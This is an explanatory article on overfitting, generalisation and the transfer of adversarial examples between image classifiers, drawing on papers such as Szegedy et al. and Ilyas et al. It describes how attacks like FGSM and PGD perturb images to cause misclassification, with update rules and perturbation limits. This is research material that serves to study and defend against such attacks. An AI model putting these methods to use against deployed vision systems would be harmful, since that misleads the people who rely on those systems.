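# Overfitting, generalisation and adversarial transfer: what shared errors and test accuracy show about learning

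## What do overfitting, generalisation and adversarial transfer mean?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "7". Its makers collect images with known labels, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters of a model, usually a neural network, until its outputs match the labels. A model generalises when it also labels images outside that collection correctly. It overfits when it has matched the collection in ways that do not work on other images.

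Adversarial examples are images with a small, deliberate change, often too faint for a person to notice, that make an otherwise accurate classifier give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported that an example made for one network often misleads another. Researchers now call this transfer. Whether such failures are a kind of overfitting depends partly on definitions, because people use "overfitting" for several faults and an ordinary test score measures only one kind of generalisation.

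### Training error, test error and the gap between them

Researchers usually split one collection of labelled images at random into a training set, which they use to fit the model, and a test set, which they set aside until the model is finished. Three collections are especially common in this field: MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in a thousand classes).

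Because images are assigned to the training and test sets at random, any regularity in the collection appears in both, whether or not it makes sense. Statisticians express this by assuming that all the images are drawn independently from one distribution ("i.i.d."). Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain that this assumption requires both the process that generates the images and the process that samples them to be identical for the two sets.

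Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish two quantities here. The empirical error is the average error on the n images of the test set, and the expected error is the average over an unlimited supply of images from the same source:

empirical error = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

expected error = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here f is the model, x an image and y its correct label. In the simplest case ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The first quantity is a sound estimate of the second if the test data are independent of the model, are drawn independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. The last condition is easy to check. With a true error of 5% and 10,000 test images, chance moves the measured error by about 0.2 percentage points (the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000).

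Even picking the best of many models by their test scores breaks the independence condition. The blog post *train test split* (2025) simulates this with 24 model settings and a deliberately small test set of 100 examples. Over 600 runs, the selected model's test accuracy exceeded its true accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points.

Training error does not meet the same condition, because the model depends on the training images. The textbook chapter *Generalization* explains that training error is therefore, in general, a biased estimate of the true error. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the difference between expected error and training error the generalisation gap. Researchers cannot observe the expected error, so in practice they use the test error instead.

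A model with a small gap between training and test error can still perform poorly. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers that had no errors on the training set and a 1.64% error rate on the test set. One of their linear classifiers had error rates of 6.7% on the training set and 7.4% on the test set, so its gap was less than half as large, but its test error was more than four times as high.

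All of this concerns same-distribution generalisation, which is accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data. Generalisation under shift is accuracy on data whose source or superficial statistics differ from those of the training data, and an ordinary test set does not measure it.

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, define an adversarial example as an input that someone designs to cause a mistake although it resembles a valid input to a human. The human half of that definition is hard to put into an equation, so researchers replace it with a limit ε on the size of the change. An image x′ is then an adversarial example for the model f if

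f(x) = y, f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, which is a way of measuring size. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of ε lets every pixel value change by up to ε. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over many. A value of ε is meaningful only when the norm is given. On CIFAR-10, a common L-infinity limit is 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale, or about 0.03 on a 0–1 scale. Each image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by the full amount gives an L2 size of about 1.7 on the 0–1 scale.

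The limit on the size of an adversarial change only approximates human perception, and it fails at large values. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any image uniform grey. At small values, the direction of the change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until the digits were hardly readable, and accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

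Finding such a direction is a search. Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the pixels to increase the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in four steps:

1. Start from the original image plus a random perturbation within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to raise the loss.
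3. Move every pixel a small distance α in its direction.
4. Pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit, then return to step 2.

For the L-infinity norm, one round of steps 2 to 4 is

x(t+1) = Clip[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(x(t), y)) ].

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), takes a single step of the full allowed size, ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of PGD and tested against twenty, with a step size of 2 and an ε of 8. PGD could get stuck at a poor solution, so they restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will rarely do much better, but it doesn't rule out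 stronger attacks of other kinds.

The attack in these steps is untargeted, because any wrong answer counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class in advance and changes the pixels to make the model predict it.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training loop. At each step the procedure makes adversarial versions of the current training images, keeps their correct labels, and updates the parameters on them. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

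min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the worst perturbation δ, and the outer minimum is the search for parameters θ that perform well despite it.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation size. The 2017 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training, so the robust network was less accurate on those images. A better search for perturbations of the same size can only lower robust accuracy, so any measured figure is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack of that size.

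The bound can be very loose. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet network on single-step adversarial examples. At a limit of 16, the network correctly classified 73.9% of single-step examples but 1.5% of examples from a many-step attack.

### The transfer rate

Suppose an attacker uses model A to turn an image x into x′. The transfer rate from A to B is a conditional probability:

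T(A→B) = P( B(x′) ≠ y, given that A(x) = y and A(x′) ≠ y ).

If P examples fool model A and Q of those also fool model B, the rate is Q/P. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) call this the fooling rate in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*. Raw counts would be misleading because they rise with A's accuracy. A more accurate source model correctly classifies more images, which leaves more to attack, as *TREND* (2020) explains.

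Suppose model A classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and the attack succeeds on 800 of those. Model B misclassifies 200 of the 800 altered images, so the transfer rate is 25%. Whether that is a lot depends on how B classified the same 800 images before they were altered. If B got 8 of them wrong, nearly all of its 200 errors are due to the perturbation. If B got 160 wrong, and those stayed wrong, the perturbation added only 40 errors among the 640 images that B had right, or about 6%.

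*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) includes the correction in its definition by counting only images that both models classify correctly to begin with. Under this definition, the 25% becomes 24% in the first case (192 of 792) and 6% in the second.

Kurakin and colleagues compared two copies of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, that differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of their training examples. When they altered images with a many-step attack on copy A, copy B misclassified 32% of them. But these networks misclassify about 22% of ordinary ImageNet images. Among the images that A classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, B misclassified 13%. A classifies about 78% of images correctly, and the attack fooled it on nearly all of those, so these images account for only about 10 of the 32 percentage points. The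 remaining 22 or so come from images that A already had wrong. Even 13% is probably too high as a measure of transfer, because Kurakin and colleagues did not require B to have classified the unaltered image correctly.

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, reports the share of all altered images that B misclassifies, whether or not they fool A, instead of the conditional rate. Because papers use different measures, their percentages are often not comparable.

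The transfer rate depends as much on the attack as on the pair of models. The rate between the same two copies of Inception v3 was 56% for FGSM, 46% for a basic many-step attack and 13% for the attack described above, which steers towards the class to which A assigns the lowest probability. This last attack was the most effective against A itself. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, a plain many-step attack on the network ResNet-50 fooled it on 99.6% of images but fooled Inception v3 on only 17.7%. GRA, a more recent attack, also used ResNet-50 as the source and fooled Inception v3 on 81.9%. A low transfer rate may therefore reflect a poor choice of attack, so it is weak evidence that two models share no weaknesses. A high rate is much better evidence that they do share some, provided that B's ordinary errors have been excluded.

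Untargeted transfer shows only that B also misclassifies the input. Targeted transfer requires B to output the class the attacker chose, which rarely happens by chance when there are a thousand classes.

### Three things that people call overfitting

"Overfitting" has no settled meaning. *What is overfitting?* (2021) lists adaptive, benign, tempered, catastrophic and sequential overfitting as recent terms, and notes that it is often unclear which basic concept they refer to. Researchers also apply the word to attacks. Gu and colleagues say that adversarial examples that work only on model A result from overfitting to A. The argument about adversarial examples needs separate names for three faults of the classifier.

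**Overfitting to the sample** is the textbook kind. Suppose most of the foxes in a training set happen to face left. A network that uses this to recognise foxes will be more accurate on the training images and less accurate on new ones from the same source, which widens the generalisation gap.

A **model-specific quirk** is an error that one trained network makes and that disappears when the network is retrained from a different random start. Because training starts from random parameters, two runs on the same data produce different networks, which may have almost the same test accuracy but disagree on particular images. A quirk may not affect test accuracy at all if it occurs only on altered images that an ordinary test set would almost never contain. Szegedy and colleagues distinguished overfitting to a particular model from overfitting to a particular training set.

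**Reliance on a surface cue** is different because the cue predicts the label throughout the dataset. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but it did no better than random guessing when location no longer indicated the shape, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

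Researchers disagree about whether this last fault counts as overfitting. Geirhos and colleagues use "overfitting features" only for features that fail on a test set from the same source as the training data, and call location a "shortcut feature". *train test split* reports that the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht includes failures on data that differ from the training data under the label "contextual overfitting".

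The three faults lead to different expectations about transfer. In the table, an attacker uses A to make adversarial examples, and "transfer" means the errors B makes on those examples beyond its ordinary ones.

| Cause of A's errors | Effect on the ordinary test score | B learns from the same data | B learns from disjoint data, same source | B learns from data of another source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
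| Accidents of the training sample | Lowers it | Transfer likely | Little transfer | Little transfer |
| Quirk of one trained network | Often none | Little transfer | Little transfer | Little transfer |
| Surface cue of the dataset | None, or raises it | Transfer | Transfer | Little transfer, unless the other source has the same cue |

These are only tendencies. For example, two networks can fit the same accidental pattern in different ways, which would weaken transfer even if they were trained on the same data. Real networks may also have all three faults at once, so a transfer rate of 30% could combine cues that the networks share in some images with quirks specific to one network in the rest.

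The sharpest test of the first two explanations is to train A and B on disjoint sets of images from one source. If A's adversarial examples still fool B at a rate well above B's ordinary error, neither sampling accidents nor quirks particular to one model can explain the shared errors. A surface cue could still explain them, because a random split puts the cue in both halves. So could a non-robust feature, which is a pattern that predicts the label everywhere but is easy to reverse with a small perturbation. Distinguishing these two explanations requires data from another source. Even then, A and B usually share an architecture or a training method, which alone might lead them to make the same errors whatever images they learned from.

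## Does transfer rule out random overfitting?

Neural networks have so many parameters that they could fit the training images and still behave arbitrarily everywhere else. One early explanation of adversarial examples was therefore that they are accidents: training settles the answers on the training images, and chance settles them in the gaps between. The main argument against this explanation comes from transfer:

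1. If adversarial errors were accidents of one fit, separately trained models would make different errors.
2. Separately trained models often make the same errors.
3. So the errors they share are not accidents of one fit.

Szegedy and colleagues concluded from their first experiments that adversarial examples are "not just the results of overfitting" to one model or one training set. The word "just" is needed because the argument applies only to the examples that transfer, and the rest could still be accidents.

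"One fit" also covers both model-specific quirks and overfitting to the sample. Retraining on the same images tests only for quirks.

### Transfer between models with the same training images

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change r that moves an image x into a chosen wrong class l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image is hard to find exactly, so the search for it is numerical and approximate. Because the search minimises the change, the altered image is only just inside the wrong class. This is a demanding test of transfer, since a second model will still classify the image correctly if its boundary lies slightly further out.

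They trained six models on MNIST. Three were linear classifiers with different penalties on large weights. Two were networks with two hidden layers, named after the number of units in each layer (100-100-10 and 200-200-10). The last was a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that first learns to reproduce its input. The table omits the linear classifier with the middle penalty. Each percentage is the share of altered training images that the model in that column misclassified. Sizes are root-mean-square changes per pixel, on a 0–1 scale.

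| Source of the altered images | Size of change | Linear, weak penalty | Linear, strong penalty | 100-100-10 | 200-200-10 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on linear, weak penalty | 0.062 | 100% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Attack on linear, strong penalty | 0.14 | 71.9% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| Attack on 100-100-10 | 0.058 | 28.9% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Attack on 200-200-10 | 0.065 | 38.2% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
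| Attack on autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 0.1 | 5.0% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 0.3 | 15.6% | 22.7% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| No change (ordinary training error) | 0 | 6.7% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |

Adversarial examples made for the 200-200-10 network caused 20.3% error on the 100-100-10 network, but transfer in the other direction caused only 6.6%. Random noise of size 0.1, which is larger than the perturbations in either set of examples, caused no errors in either network, so both figures are evidence of a shared weakness. But even at the higher error rate, the 100-100-10 network classified about four in five examples correctly.

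The column for the strongly penalised linear classifier shows why the baseline matters. This classifier gets 21.2% of the unaltered images wrong, so its errors of 21% to 25% on the altered images are little evidence of transfer. Examples made for it fooled the two networks almost half the time, though the changes were more than twice as large as those made for the networks themselves. Size alone does not explain this, because noise of size 0.3 caused at most 5% error in those networks. But because the changes differed in size, the 48.1% and 20.3% figures are not directly comparable.

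Transfer rates can differ between the two directions even when the models' decision boundaries, the surfaces where a model's answer changes, are much alike. Some researchers have taken the asymmetry as evidence that the boundaries are not similar, since similarity runs both ways. Katzir and Elovici (2021) reply in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that transfer depends on where the second model's boundary lies relative to one particular image and its altered version. The two directions use different altered images, and in this case the changes for the 200-200-10 network were also about 12% larger.

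### Transfer between models with different training images

All of these models learned from the same images and could have picked up the same chance patterns in them. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000. They trained a 100-100-10 network and a 123-456-10 network on the first half, and another 100-100-10 network on the second. Each network had zero error on the half it was trained on and about 2% error on the test set. This time, the researchers altered test images to make the attacks, so none of the networks had seen the original images in training.

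| Size of change | Error of the other network trained on the same half | Error of networks trained on the opposite half | Error from random noise of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.06 (smallest that works) | 6.25% and 26.2% | 5.1% to 8.2% | 2.2% to 2.6% |
| 0.1 (same directions, scaled up) | 96% and 98% | 22% to 50% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

At the smallest size, transfer to the opposite half was only about 3 to 6 percentage points above the effect of noise, which is weak evidence that the errors are universal. The scaled-up changes provide much stronger evidence. Networks with no training images in common misclassified 22% to 50% of the images changed this way, roughly ten to twenty times the error from noise, and accidents of one sample cannot explain a rate that high.

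However, the same experiment suggests that the choice of training images matters a great deal. At size 0.1, two networks with different architectures but the same training images shared nearly all their errors, while two networks with the same architecture but different training images shared 27% or 43%, depending on the direction. The experiment used only three networks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

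Later work also found that adversarial examples transfer between models trained on disjoint data, but the rate varied with the type of classifier. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, split MNIST into five disjoint sets of 10,000 images and trained five kinds of classifier on each set. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regressions, which are linear classifiers. The rate between deep networks was at least 49%. Transfer was weaker between support vector machines (which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples), between decision trees, and between nearest-neighbour classifiers (which copy the labels of the most similar training images). The attack on the deep networks and logistic regressions changed pixels by up to 0.3, so their rates are for much larger changes than Szegedy and colleagues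 used.

Transfer between different kinds of classifier varied even more. In a separate test with one classifier of each kind, all trained on the full training set, the decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples, depending on which classifier they were made to fool. The deep network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. Part of this spread arose because Papernot and colleagues could not match the size of the changes across attacks. The changes made to fool the decision tree were about a tenth as large as the others.

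Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, varied the overlap between two models' training images from none to complete, while keeping the number of images constant. They measured success by the fall in the second model's accuracy, so errors it already made did not count. Success did not vary with overlap as expected, and the pattern differed between datasets. The wide gap between same-half and opposite-half transfer on MNIST may therefore not hold on other datasets.

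### When models agree on the wrong answer

Two models can both misclassify an image for unrelated reasons, but coincidence is a less likely explanation if they also give it the same wrong label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested for this agreement on MNIST. They made adversarial examples for a maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, then gave the examples to two simpler models. One was softmax regression, a linear classifier with an output for each class. The other was a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond strongly only to images near a particular point.

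| | Softmax regression | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong label, out of all the maxout network's errors | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Same wrong label, out of the images that both models got wrong | 84.6% | 54.3% |
| Implied share of the maxout network's errors that the model also got wrong | 65% | 29% |

The last row is the first row divided by the second. It shows that most of the difference between 54.6% and 16.0% is because the RBF network made fewer errors on these images, so the second row is the better measure of agreement.

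How much agreement would chance produce? Suppose that two models choose independently among the nine wrong digits, and that each picks digit k with probability pₖ. They then agree with probability

Σ pₖ².

If all nine wrong digits are equally likely, expected agreement is 1/9, or about 11%. But they rarely are, and any preference the models share raises the figure. If one digit gets half the wrong answers and the other eight split the rest evenly, expected agreement is 28%. If two digits get half each, it is 50%. To reach 84.6% this way, both models would have to give the same digit for about 92% of their wrong answers.

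Some networks do strongly prefer certain classes. When Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy fed random noise to a maxout network, 45.3% of its confident answers were 5 and none were 8. Two independent models with that preference would agree at least 24% of the time. Goodfellow's later article *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* mentions a network that labelled roughly 70% of noise samples as horses, a preference that would produce at least 49% agreement. Noise images are not adversarial examples, so these figures only illustrate how much the baseline can vary.

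On real images, preferences also depend on the picture. For example, any classifier may give a badly drawn 4 a higher score for 9 than for 0. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, measured this with seven networks and 19,025 images that all seven classified correctly. Of the adversarial examples that transferred, 71% were classified as one of the model's top five predictions for the unaltered image, and about 60% as one of its top three. The top prediction was the correct class, so about 60% of the errors went to the two wrong classes, out of 999, that the model had ranked highest. If two models had the same two runners-up and chose between them evenly and independently, they would agree on one of those two classes about 18% of the time, compared with 0.1% agreement if they guessed uniformly among all the wrong classes.

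The RBF network's 54.3% is not very impressive, because two models choosing at random between the same two plausible digits would agree almost as often. The 84.6% for softmax regression is much harder to explain as chance. It could mean that the perturbation pushes both models towards the same digit, that the original image already strongly resembled that digit, or both. Either way, the shared preference is systematic, which is evidence against independent accidents but not against accidents of the sample, because this test did not use separate training sets.

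### Averaging over twelve networks

If adversarial examples exploited the quirks of individual networks, averaging several networks should remove most of them, because a change that fooled one network would not fool the others, and their outputs would outweigh its error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained twelve maxout networks on MNIST, using different random seeds for the initial weights, the order of the images and the units temporarily switched off during training. They then attacked the ensemble with the single-step method (FGSM), changing each pixel by 0.25.

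The ensemble of twelve networks had an error rate of 91.1% on inputs changed to fool the whole ensemble, and 87.9% on inputs changed to fool only one member. Quirks of a single network can hardly explain the second figure, since the other eleven networks were not used to design those changes. The size of the changes also can hardly explain it, since random noise of size 0.3 did little harm to the networks of Szegedy and colleagues.

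The result is strong for this attack, but it may not carry over to others. A change of 0.25 per pixel is large, and FGSM examples transfer unusually well, as they did between the two copies of Inception v3. An attack fitted more closely to one network could exploit more errors specific to that network. The twelve networks also differed only in their seeds, so the test could not rule out that their shared errors came from accidents of the training sample they had in common.

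### Overfitting or underfitting?

In his lectures, Goodfellow presented these results as a choice between two explanations. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy* (Goodfellow, 2017) includes one slide on adversarial examples from overfitting and another on adversarial examples from "excessive linearity". *What are adversarial examples?* (Chadha, 2020), a set of notes on Goodfellow's Stanford lecture, records the reasoning that retrained models made the same mistakes, so the cause must be systematic rather than random, and might be underfitting.

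Levine derives three predictions from the overfitting explanation in *Adversarial Examples*, a set of Berkeley lecture slides that draws on Goodfellow's material. If overfitting causes adversarial examples, different models should have very different ones, simple models, such as linear models, should not have them, and decision boundaries near them should be highly irregular.

The second prediction clearly fails. The weakly penalised linear classifier of Szegedy and colleagues barely overfitted, yet a change of only 0.062 fooled it, compared with 0.058 for the 100-100-10 network, which had fitted its training set perfectly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. These results are better evidence than transfer that adversarial examples do not require overfitting, but they do not prove that the errors of deep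 networks have the same cause as those of linear models.

The third prediction concerns a suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial inputs might resemble the rational numbers, extremely rare yet close to every image. Two models would then be unlikely to share them. But when Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moved an image steadily in the FGSM direction, it continued to be misclassified over a wide range of perturbation sizes. Broad regions of error are much more likely to overlap between models than isolated points.

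"Underfitting" is not quite the right word for the alternative, because it usually means that a model cannot fit its training data, and the 100-100-10 network had no training errors. A lack of capacity is not the problem either. A large enough network with one hidden layer can in principle represent a function that resists small changes to its input, and adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

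The statistical terms bias and variance fit better than "random overfitting". Variance is the part of a model's error that changes with the training sample or the random start, and bias is the part that stays the same. Transfer is evidence that a good deal of adversarial error behaves like bias. This would also explain Goodfellow's report that the usual remedies for variance (averaging over models, penalising large weights and adding noise in training) all failed to solve the problem.

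The reading-group slides *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) offer another interpretation, in which nothing is wrong with the fit and the network is "doing exactly what it's designed to do". The slides point out that even ten million images leave big gaps in a space with so many dimensions, and that training to do well on such images doesn't reward stable answers in the gaps.

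### What shared errors leave open

Katzir and Elovici attribute a model's decision boundaries to the data, the algorithm and luck. Retraining changes the luck, and training on disjoint sets also changes the sample. But neither changes the source of the images or, in most of these experiments, the training method, so an error that comes from either will remain after both changes.

A surface cue is one such source of error. If every photograph of a ship in a dataset had a faint blue tint, an attacker could fool networks trained on separate halves of it by removing the tint. The networks' shared errors would come from relying on the tint rather than from random overfitting, but they would not show that the networks had learned what ships look like.

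A bias in the training method could also cause transfer, such as the tendency towards nearly linear functions that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy blamed. Geometry could cause it too. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that, under one mathematical model of how images arise, any two classifiers with almost no ordinary error must share some adversarial perturbations. But transfer is not inevitable in general, and *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) constructs cases where it does not occur.

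Partial transfer is even harder to interpret. A rate of 30% might mean that 30% of the examples fool almost every retrained network and the rest fool none, or that each example fools about 30% of networks. Testing only one other network cannot distinguish these patterns. The first would suggest a mixture of shared weaknesses and quirks of the original network, and the second a weakness that chance makes stronger in some networks than in others.

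Katzir and Elovici therefore made 100 different adversarial examples from each of 1,000 MNIST test images, and tried them all on 100 networks that differed from the original only in their random starting parameters. For each example, they calculated the share of networks it fooled. The standard deviation of this share averaged 0.02 among examples from the same image, compared with 0.18 across all examples. Whether an example transferred therefore depended mainly on the image and hardly at all on which of the 100 changes they applied. One possible reason is that some digits lie close to the decision boundary in every network. However, their attack stops very near the boundary, and larger changes might behave differently.

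The share of adversarial examples that seem to exploit quirks of a single network can also depend on how large a change the attacker may make. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network and checked how each successful example affected four retrained copies. They compared the shift in the copies' average output with the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. When changes were limited to 1 on the 0–255 brightness scale, 23.1% of the successful examples caused a shift of less than 1% of that difference, as one would expect if they exploited a quirk of the original network. With a limit of 8, 0.0% did.

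## Do adversarial perturbations contain patterns that predict real labels?

Networks trained on separate sets of images can make the same adversarial errors, so quirks of one network's training cannot be the whole cause. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that much of the cause is in the data. They argue that ordinary training, which rewards only accuracy, leads networks to rely on non-robust features. These features also predict the labels of new images, but an attacker can easily reverse them.

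If this is right, a perturbation that makes a network label a cat as a deer contains some of the patterns the network uses to recognise real deer. A second network should then be able to learn something about real deer from such perturbations alone.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

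E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0.

It is γ-robustly useful if it still goes with the label after the worst perturbation δ that the attacker may make:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0.

A useful non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second even with γ = 0, so an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class on average.

For example, suppose a program takes two measurements from each image. The first, a broad cue, averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second, a faint cue, averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both follow normal distributions, they are equally good predictors. An attacker can shift either measurement by up to 0.2.

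| | Broad cue | Faint cue |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, E[y · f(x)] | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.57 | −0.71 |
| Accuracy of the cue alone | 84% | 84% |
| Accuracy under attack | 79% | 16% |

Dividing the broad cue by 1.41 and the faint cue by 0.141 gives each a variance of 1. The faint cue's usefulness is therefore 0.1/0.141 = 0.71 before the attack and (0.1 − 0.2)/0.141 = −0.71 after it.

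The most accurate classifier in this example uses both cues and gives the faint one ten times as much weight per unit, because the faint cue varies so little within a class. The classifier is right 92% of the time, but a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.2 lowers its accuracy to about 50%. A classifier that ignored the faint cue would be less accurate on ordinary images but much harder to fool. Ilyas and colleagues analyse the general case of two normal distributions and show that the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance, the L2 norm, and the one given by the data's natural variation.

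The formal definition of non-robust features proves little about real photographs. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls it vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart with the same values on all real data. The evidence that adversarial perturbations contain patterns that predict real labels must therefore come from experiments.

### The relabelling experiment

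The main experiment has six steps, given here with the settings for CIFAR-10:

1. Train a first network, a ResNet-50, on the training images in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. In the random version, every class is equally likely. In the shifted version, the target is always the next class in the list, so that every cat becomes a "deer" and every dog a "frog".
3. Use 100 steps of PGD to change the image until the first network assigns it to the target class, with an L2 limit of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, that is about 2 units per value on the 0–255 brightness scale.
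4. Label the altered image with the target class. To a person, the image looks unchanged and the label looks wrong.
5. Train a second network from scratch on these altered images and their new labels.
6. Test the second network on the original test images, unaltered and with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which combines some ImageNet classes into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

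| Training set of the second network | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, shifted target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be 10% accurate. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in its nine groups are dogs. Accuracy may therefore depend heavily on the dog group.

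Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain why random overfitting would produce a different result. Suppose the first network relied on an accidental pattern unrelated to the classes in new images. PGD would add that pattern to the training images, and the second network would learn it and then fail on real test images, where the pattern is no help. The second network's accuracy on those images was 63.3%, which implies that the perturbations contained something that also helps to classify images neither network had trained on.

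The result is repeatable: Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with shifted ones.

### Why shifted labels are the harder test

A weakness of the random version is that even a very slight change to a robust feature can make that feature useful for predicting the label, because the labels are independent of what the images visibly show.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attacker can change it by at most 0.1. When the labels are random, half of the images labelled "cat" show dogs, so the feature averages 0 among them. The attack then adds 0.1 to the feature in each of these images to push it towards "cat", so the average rises to 0.1. Over thousands of images, a network can easily detect a difference of that size. If it learns to associate positive values with cats, it will classify real cats and dogs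 perfectly without using any non-robust feature.

In the shifted version, the same feature misleads the network. With only two classes, every image labelled "dog" shows a cat. The attack lowers the feature from 1 to 0.9, which is still a strong sign of a cat, so the network learns that positive values mean "dog". It will then get real images wrong. A network that relies on robust features should therefore do worse than guessing in this version.

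In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several comments that the online journal *Distill* published on the paper, Goh (2019) measured how much robust features could contribute. Goh trained a new linear model on only ten features, taken from a linear classifier trained to resist attacks, and tested it on the CIFAR-10 test set. Accuracy was 23.5% with the random labels and 6.81% with the shifted labels, which is below chance.

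Goh compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result. The matching CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Ten simple robust features are therefore enough to achieve about a quarter of the second network's improvement over the 10% expected from guessing. More complex robust features might achieve more, so this is a lower bound on what leakage could explain, not a measure of what the second network used. For the shifted labels, Goh found no leakage and concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy.

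Two further results from Ilyas and colleagues support that conclusion. For the shifted version, they scored the second network's prediction on each test image against both the correct class and the next class in the list. They also repeated the experiment with an adversarially trained first network, whose predictions rarely change under such small perturbations.

| First network | Second network gives the correct class | Second network gives the next class |
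|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarial training | 5.8% | 65.5% |

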